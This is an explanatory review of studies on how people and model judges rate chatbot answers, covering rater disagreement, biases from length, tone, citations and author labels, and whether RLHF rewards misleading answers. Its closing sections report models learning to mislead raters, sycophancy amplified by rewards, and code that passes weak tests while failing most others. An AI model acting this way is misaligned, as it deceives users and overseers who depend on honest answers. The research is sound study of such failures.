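If knowledge matters, experts and ordinary raters should sometimes reach different verdicts on the same output. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which they did, although it concerned safety, not correctness. The researchers used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. A safety specialist labeled the chatbot's last reply in each conversation as safe or unsafe, and a pool of five others checked the label. Then 104 Americans with varied backgrounds rated all 350 conversations.

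The specialists disagreed with the majority of the ordinary raters in 34% of the conversations. In 30% the specialists said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. With 104 raters, a few careless people are very unlikely to explain this gap, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not close it.

Greater knowledge is only one possible explanation. The specialists also write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have applied a stricter rule to replies that they and the public understood equally well. Majority voting probably contributed too, because it discards the views of a large minority, and about a third of all individual ratings in this set were "unsafe". If a reply counted as unsafe whenever a third of raters objected to it, the public's verdicts would probably be much closer to the specialists'.

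The study has no third verdict to check the other two against, so it cannot show who was more accurate. An expert's verdict would deserve more weight on a factual question, such as the right dose of a medicine, because the question has a correct answer and the expert is more likely to know it. But the people a joke is about may notice something harmful in it that a specialist misses.

### Age, gender, ethnicity and country

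In one of the 350 conversations studied in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they get back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States explains the difference between Black and White raters.

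The example shows that background can strongly affect a particular verdict, but it is not typical, since the researchers chose it as an illustration. To estimate the usual effect, Homan and colleagues analyzed ratings of 1,340 conversations, including those 350, by 252 raters in the United States and India. Their statistical model separated the effect of raters' backgrounds from individual raters' habits and differences between conversations.

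On average, neither ethnicity nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find something wrong with a reply, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a reply unsafe. Comparing all women with all men would hide both patterns because they go in opposite directions.

These estimates are based on few people. The data include 46 South Asian raters, 24 other Asian raters of both sexes and 10 Indigenous raters, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could create an apparent group difference. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation explained by recorded characteristics only from 28.1% to 29.7%. The 29.7% still overstates the role of background, because it includes the effect of which batch of conversations a person rated, which was the largest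 effect of all.

The effect of age is unclear. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the paper's text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to the caption of the corresponding chart. For the lynching-tree reply, at least, the oldest group was more likely than the youngest to answer "unsafe" (67% against 55%).

The DICES raters also answered a question about misinformation, which is closer to correctness. But the published comparisons combine it with the other safety questions, so a reply counts as unsafe if the rater objects to it for any reason. A difference between two groups could therefore come from what they believe is false, what they find hateful, or both.

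#### Differences between countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger collection, with 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions. Each rater judged how offensive a few dozen English social media comments were on a five-point scale. People, not models, wrote the comments, but developers use similar ratings to teach chatbots what to avoid.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same data and found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) to 1.19 in Arab countries. The regional differences remained when the researchers took account of age, gender or social status. They also remained, but were somewhat smaller, when raters had a definition of extremely offensive language.

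Yet region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country another 2.9%, while differences between individual raters explained 39.5%. The rest presumably came from the comments and from unexplained variation. Both findings can be true because the study had more than 500 raters in most regions, so even a small difference between averages is unlikely to be chance. But knowing which country a person lives in barely helps predict how that person will rate a comment.

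This affects how many raters a developer needs. Averaging the ratings of several people from the same place divides the individual part of the variation by the number of people. It takes about 11 raters to reduce that part to the size of the country and region part (39.5 / 11 = 3.6), ignoring all other noise. If a panel has one rater from each of three countries, its verdict will depend far more on which three individuals took part than on where they live.

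The same arithmetic casts doubt on some of the more striking examples. Davani and colleagues list comments that divided the regions evenly, including one about transgender athletes that four regions judged offensive and four did not. But most comments had only about three raters per region, so replacing one rater with someone from the same region who had a different temperament could have changed that region's judgment.

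Raters from the same region also agreed poorly. On a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does, they scored between 0.09 and 0.14, while raters from different regions scored between 0.09 and 0.11. Age predicted agreement no better. *GRASP*, a 2023 analysis that includes these data, found that raters aged 18 to 30 agreed with each other slightly more than with older people (0.115 against 0.107), but those aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less than with everyone else (0.089 against 0.104).

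Some of the regional difference may come from language. Raters could say that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2–4% elsewhere. Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English less well than people in the other regions, so perhaps they were more willing to admit confusion, or noticed slang and allusions that others missed. Davani and colleagues removed the responses in which raters reported not understanding before comparing regions, but they could not remove ratings from people who misunderstood a comment without realizing it.

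#### Values within a country

Individual values account for some of the variation in ratings that country does not. The raters also completed a questionnaire about their moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination). Their offensiveness ratings were 0.14 higher for each point by which their care score exceeded their country's average, and 0.05 higher for each such point on purity. The country averages had no significant effect, although such an effect would be hard to detect with only 21 countries.

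Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six groups with similar moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07, lower than in any region, to 0.18, higher than in any region. Recruiting people who share values will therefore not reliably produce agreement either, and much of the difference in strictness between raters remains unexplained even after researchers ask about their background and morals.

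## How wording, length, citations and source labels change the verdict

The same rater can judge two equally accurate answers differently because one is longer, sounds more confident or includes a citation. Readers who can't check an answer have little else to judge it by. Such a cue is useful if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but it biases readers if it only makes them more confident in both. The best experiments change only the cue and test whether readers get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

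### Length and explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most knew too little about the subjects to check the answers. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it picked, relative to the other options. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

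They scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. Calibration error shows how far confidence departs from accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and average the differences:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 55% are right. The reader's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Discrimination is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always tells right answers from wrong ones scores 1.

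The calibration gap is the amount by which readers' calibration error exceeds the model's. The discrimination gap is the amount by which readers' discrimination falls short of the model's, as in this table:

| Model | Questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
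| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also had a much higher calibration error than all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers spread evenly across levels of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so a reader who expected better accuracy based on everyday use would look overconfident. But this can't explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which answers a reader trusts more.

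In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain the same answers at different lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Another 179 people read these versions, and their confidence in the answers rose with each increase in length. They did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

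Length therefore biased people's judgments in this experiment. It might be a reasonable sign of correctness in other settings, since a person who knows a subject can usually say more about it, but a language model can write a hundred fluent words supporting almost any answer.

An explanation can also make people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it gave links to sources. Without links, an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67% to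 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. When Theta explained its answer, participants rated how well it justified that answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

Explanations may still do more good than harm if the model is usually right. If people responded in the same way to a model with 90% accuracy, explanations would raise their own accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because they would accept more of its right answers. But they would be even less likely to notice when it was wrong. These figures come from questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so they may not hold for easier ones.

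#### Whether there is a best length

A small study by researchers at the software company SAP suggests that medium-length explanations help people most, but the evidence is weak. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. The researchers had given seven of the answers a wrong conclusion. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

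| Length of the answer | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The intervals are wide and overlap. A bigger weakness is that the paper describes only one answer to each problem, so the short, medium and long answers were about different problems. There were only seven wrong answers, an average of two or three per length, so one medium-length answer with an obvious mistake could have produced much of the difference. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by showing different people answers of different lengths to the same question.

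People don't always favor the longer of two answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed two collections in which researchers had picked the better of two answers to a scientific question. Length made no clear difference in SciArena, which had 12,249 comparisons, but in ResearchQA, which had 169, an answer's chance of winning rose by 21 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. The collections differ in their raters, models and methods of gathering choices, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The raters may also have liked something that long answers tend to have, such as more complete coverage.

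### Confident wording and general impressions

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed that an answer's tone could distort crowdworkers' ratings. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for factual and other errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

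The crowdworkers thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These results exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the models had to be cautious. The main weakness is that the researchers checked the answers themselves and knew what they hoped to find. They partly acknowledge this by calling their labels not strictly unbiased.

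Difficult vocabulary had less effect. Hosking and colleagues also asked models to write either in simple words or like an expert using technical terms. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers.

A poor general impression of an answer can also affect how people judge its facts. In another test, the researchers paired prompts with answers that the same model had written for different prompts. The crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. When raters score accuracy, relevance and style separately, the scores may therefore partly reflect one overall opinion.

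Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence more directly, by starting explanations with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step down made readers less confident in the answer, for all three models and both kinds of question. This response helps readers only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. In this experiment, the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, so an answer with "I am not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one with "I am sure".

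### Contradictions

A contradiction is a much better reason for doubt than a modest tone, because contradictory statements can't both be true. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One of these, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one.

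These contradictions occurred naturally in the models' output, so the contradictory and consistent explanations were about different questions. The three questions may have been easier to get right. More strikingly, most participants still accepted the answer, although the explanations were short and spotting the contradiction required no special knowledge.

Contradictions between answers have a similar effect. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from a model. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the model's abilities. Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their first answer for the one in most of the passages:

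| Passages shown | First answer wrong, most passages right | First answer right, most passages wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All in agreement, or only one | 36 of 38 switched | 18 of 19 switched |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

A dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the model, but it reduced switching by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. By this measure, it didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also tested how well people understood the passages. After adjusting for other factors, they found that conflict improved scores among people who read two passages, but not among those who read three. Everyone answered the same question about Nobel laureates, so it is unclear whether either result would hold for other questions.

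### Citations

A citation is a fair sign of quality if the source exists and supports the claim, but a reader has to open the source to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether people trust cited answers more even when the citations are irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw irrelevant ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

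In one study, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations worked no better than one. They trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even irrelevant citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The main text's only direct comparison with uncited answers is for answers whose irrelevant citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust and the uncited ones 7.73, which was not a significant difference.

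Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one by holding the mouse over its number to see the web address. Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because the addresses disappointed them or because they checked answers they already doubted. Participants chose their own questions and rated only trust, so the study can't show whether citations led them to trust the correct answers.

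#### What researchers reward in citations

Hou and colleagues studied more expert readers, who could open the cited sources. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning a comparison changed with its citations, holding its length and content constant. They distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, and an answer that cites one source four times scores 0.

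Readers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. For each standard deviation of difference between two answers, the one with more diverse citations was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win in SciArena and 11.7 points more likely in ResearchQA. The one with more citations was less likely to win, by 3.5 and 6.5 points respectively. This seems reasonable, since several independent sources support a claim better than one source cited repeatedly. Readers of ResearchQA also penalized answers by about 10 points when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, which is sensible because a mismatch may mean the model invented a reference. These are correlations, and answers with varied sources may also have been better in ways the researchers did not measure.

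Four model judges, which could not open the sources, also favored diverse citations but did not penalize mismatches as strongly. Hou and colleagues then introduced errors into the reference lists of some answers without changing the text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made every judge less likely to choose the answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. A wrong year in the past lowered preference more than a year in the future, although a future year is obviously impossible. A user checking the answer would first notice links that led to the wrong pages, but swapping the links in this way lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

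### Who the reader thinks wrote the answer

The name of an author can change how people judge identical text. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies, then showed each of them 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants saw the same comments under one of four randomly assigned labels or with no label. They rated on five-point scales how logical each comment was and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter.

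| Label | Logic of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The label made almost no difference to ratings of comments without a fallacy, which averaged 3.84, so attributing a comment to a human mainly helped the fallacious ones. Participants who saw either of the two human-led labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which is consistent with reading less critically. They were just as confident in their ratings as participants who saw the AI labels.

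The text never changed, so the label's effect was pure bias. Participants who saw no label rated the fallacies much as those who saw the AI label did, so the human label seems to have raised ratings, rather than the AI label lowering them. This is odd, because people might be expected to assume that a person wrote an unlabeled news comment. The effect is also very large for a few words of labeling, almost a full point on a five-point scale, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with other texts, including answers to questions.

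Three model judges gave nearly the same ratings whatever the label, but they distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. Those people rated the sound comments about 1.4 points higher on average, compared with 1.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hiding the author from human raters may therefore work better than replacing them with one of these models, at least for this task.

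#### When readers know that a model helped

Readers don't always prefer text written only by humans. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related technical field read summaries of research papers. Each summary came in three versions: the paper authors' original, an edit of it by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half of the readers learned who had written each version, and the others had to guess.

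Readers correctly identified the source of 35 of 98 summaries, no better than the roughly 33 expected from random guessing. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully machine-written summaries for human work. Their reasons were often plausible but wrong. One reader thought a machine-written summary must come from "a well educated researcher", and another attributed the needlessly complicated phrases in a human-written summary to a model.

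Readers who knew the authorship chose the edited version 55% of the time. The overall figure of 45% implies that readers who had to guess chose it only about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The labels were accurate and both groups saw the same kinds of text, so much of the preference probably came from knowing that a person had written the summary and a model had polished it. But finding a significant preference in one group and not in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups.

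In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosing authorship made almost no difference to trust in fully machine-written summaries. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust was 0.51 without disclosure and 0.54 with it. The researchers suggest that disclosure raises trust even in these summaries, because only the second figure was significantly above zero, which they treat as a change from neutral to positive trust. But the difference between the two figures is too small to support that claim. Trust rose more for human-written summaries (from 0.38 to 0.78) and edited ones (from 0.28 to 0.83).

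Each reader first studied one version in detail and then saw all three. They chose the version they had studied only 22% of the time, when a third would be expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the extra scrutiny exposed its faults. If so, a developer who asks for a detailed review of one answer and a quick look at another may find that reviewers prefer the second only because they read it less closely.

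### When people can check

Readers need some of these cues only because they can't verify the answer. Kim and colleagues added three links to some of Theta's answers to test what happens when readers can verify them. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
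| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone improved accuracy in both columns, whereas an explanation alone helped when Theta was right and hurt when it was wrong. The researchers assigned the links at random, so this is good evidence that links caused the improvement. By these figures, links alone work best overall if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation work best if it is right more often. The comparison would change if the links were broken or irrelevant, and other researchers have found that chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist.

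Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and overall participants opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. They spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link, and about one when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still accepted its answer 63% of the time. They gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the links unopened. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened links.

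People may check more when someone is watching. In an earlier part of the same project, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and they clicked on sources at a rate of 64%. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people more time, so we can't tell from them how much extra time would help without better tools.

#### Changes to how the model presents its answer

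Hedges that reflected the model's real confidence could give readers some of the benefit of checking. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in their existing data where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with an answer to which the model gave a low probability. For all three models, readers' calibration error was lower in these cases, and they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better.

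But it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that option C is doubtful still has to choose among the other three, and these participants lacked the knowledge to do so. An accurate warning should help users more if they can look up the answer or ask an expert. It might also become more useful over time, since nobody in the simulation could learn that the model's hedges were reliable.

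A developer could instead remove the doubtful parts of an answer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 people and answers in which fact-checkers had already identified the errors. Some participants saw the errors highlighted. Others saw answers with the errors removed or replaced with vaguer wording, such as "moving to another country in the 1950s" for "moving to Paris in 1950". Participants trusted these edited answers more than the highlighted ones and thought they were just as good.

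More trust is appropriate if the answer has become more accurate, as it had here. But people made the labels, and the researchers corrected the vaguer versions by hand. An automatic system would sometimes hide a true detail and leave a false one, and readers might then trust the false one more because the rest of the answer looked free of errors. Vague wording also makes an answer harder to check, since a reader can look up whether someone moved to Paris in 1950 but has little reason to investigate "another country".

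## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters' habits matter more when developers train models on their verdicts, as in RLHF. If raters favor confident answers, a model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The argument has three steps:

1. Raters reward answers that look correct to them.
2. Training makes a model produce more of whatever earns a reward.
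3. Where a wrong answer looks better than a right one, training will therefore favor the wrong one.

The first two steps do little more than describe RLHF. The argument still needs evidence that wrong answers often look better than the right answers the model could have given. If raters catch most errors, training on their verdicts should make the model more accurate, even though they miss some.

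Training could also make the remaining errors harder to spot without teaching the model to persuade anyone. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers out of 100 and raters accept 10 of the wrong ones, a false positive rate of 25%. If training removes 20 of the errors that raters would have caught, 20 wrong answers remain and raters still accept 10 of them, so the false positive rate doubles to 50%.

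### When a reward favors the wrong answer

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They start from the standard formula for an ideal version of RLHF, which raises rewards while keeping the model close to its original behavior:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

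Here β is the strength of the training, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user the other 60%. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting and β is 1, the trained model agrees 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 64% of the time. If agreeing earns one point less, it agrees only 20% of the time. If the original model agreed just 1% of the time, a one-point advantage for agreeing would raise that to less than 3%, so models that rarely make an error are fairly safe from this effect.

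Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still teach a model to correct people, because the reward depends on how strong each preference is. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine corrections with 55% of the votes each time, but loses to a tenth with only 5%. Reward models usually use the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.20 for each narrow win and −2.94 for the heavy loss. The total is negative, so the corrections get a higher reward on average.

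Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others.

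These results support the premise for a large minority of questions. But the model wrote the 128 answers under instructions to agree or correct, and its answers without those instructions might score differently. The scores also came from reward models, so they don't show whether people would accept the answers.

### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from small models before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks. In the reading task, 35 raters saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the programming task, ten students could run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide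 whether a program was correct.

The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. For programming problems, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

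| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Increase | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and the models' accuracy barely changed, so the increase can't be explained by easy errors disappearing, as they do in the example with 40 wrong answers.

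The raters did not simply become more lenient. With the first reward used on the reading task, their approval of all answers rose by only 6 points, and their verdicts became less accurate than chance. They probably also accepted fewer of the model's right answers, unless it was right about three quarters of the time or more. The raters tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and writing slightly more tests for programs.

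After training, the reading model was better at inventing plausible evidence and less likely to contradict itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a program could earn the full reward by passing two easy tests, even if it failed every other test. The experiment shows that a model can exploit such a reward, and that the resulting programs also fool people who check in a similar way. It doesn't show how often ordinary human ratings create such a large gap between looking right and being right.

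### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems when they tried to build on the original study's code. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage. By an estimate made with GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the right answer for about 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

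When a model can't find the right answer, training can improve little except its argument. To test the effect of better information, Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

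Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up suggests it wasn't the only cause. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little and its accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. So the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. The missing text does seem to explain why the model couldn't become much more accurate.

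A bigger gap is that Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters. Their experiment undermines the claim that this training raises approval without improving accuracy, but a model with 72% accuracy still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people find them more convincing than the errors it made before training. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the model saw incomplete descriptions of roughly a third of the problems. They agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users.

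Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the re-examination, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended, and say the flawed rewards were part of the design. They hid the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long texts either. They also point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on the full text.

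The first defense is reasonable up to a point, since some raters judge answers without reading the source. But the raters in the study could consult the passage, unlike the reward models. The point about cost explains why the model saw so little of each passage, but this restriction makes the experiment less relevant to developers who can provide the full text. The original paper described its training as standard and did not mention either restriction, so readers could not tell how far the results depended on them.

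### Whether people prefer agreement to accuracy

A wrong answer can look good because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic used to train its models in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

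Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each. The crowdworkers still tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging answers to an imaginary user's misconceptions, not their own. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they sometimes share the mistake.

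Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during the training of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Selecting answers with the reward model from that training made other kinds less common. The model was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so human approval can't be the only cause.

Later studies had people talk to sycophantic models themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship. According to the 2025 preprint, participants' trust in the sycophantic model was 6–9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. This is good evidence that people reward agreement,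 but it doesn't show that they prefer factual errors, because questions about who is to blame in a quarrel often have no settled answer.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and approval. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version lower for respect than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47) and trusted it less than the ordinary model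 (3.73 against 4.26).

The policy questions had no reference answers, so these people were not choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Participants did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly better than the ordinary model, which suggests that extra flattery does little to improve ratings.

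Too much flattery may lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people replies to accounts of conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to extravagantly flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell as the flattery became excessive. A model trained on such ratings would probably learn to be supportive without being effusive, but it could still leave a user's mistake uncorrected.

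### Ratings before and after the outcome

If training on approval rewards errors because raters can't see them, letting raters find out what happened should help. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices. Another language model played the customer and rated the assistant. When it gave ratings straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. When it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television had the resolution it wanted, training raised both satisfaction and the quality of purchases.

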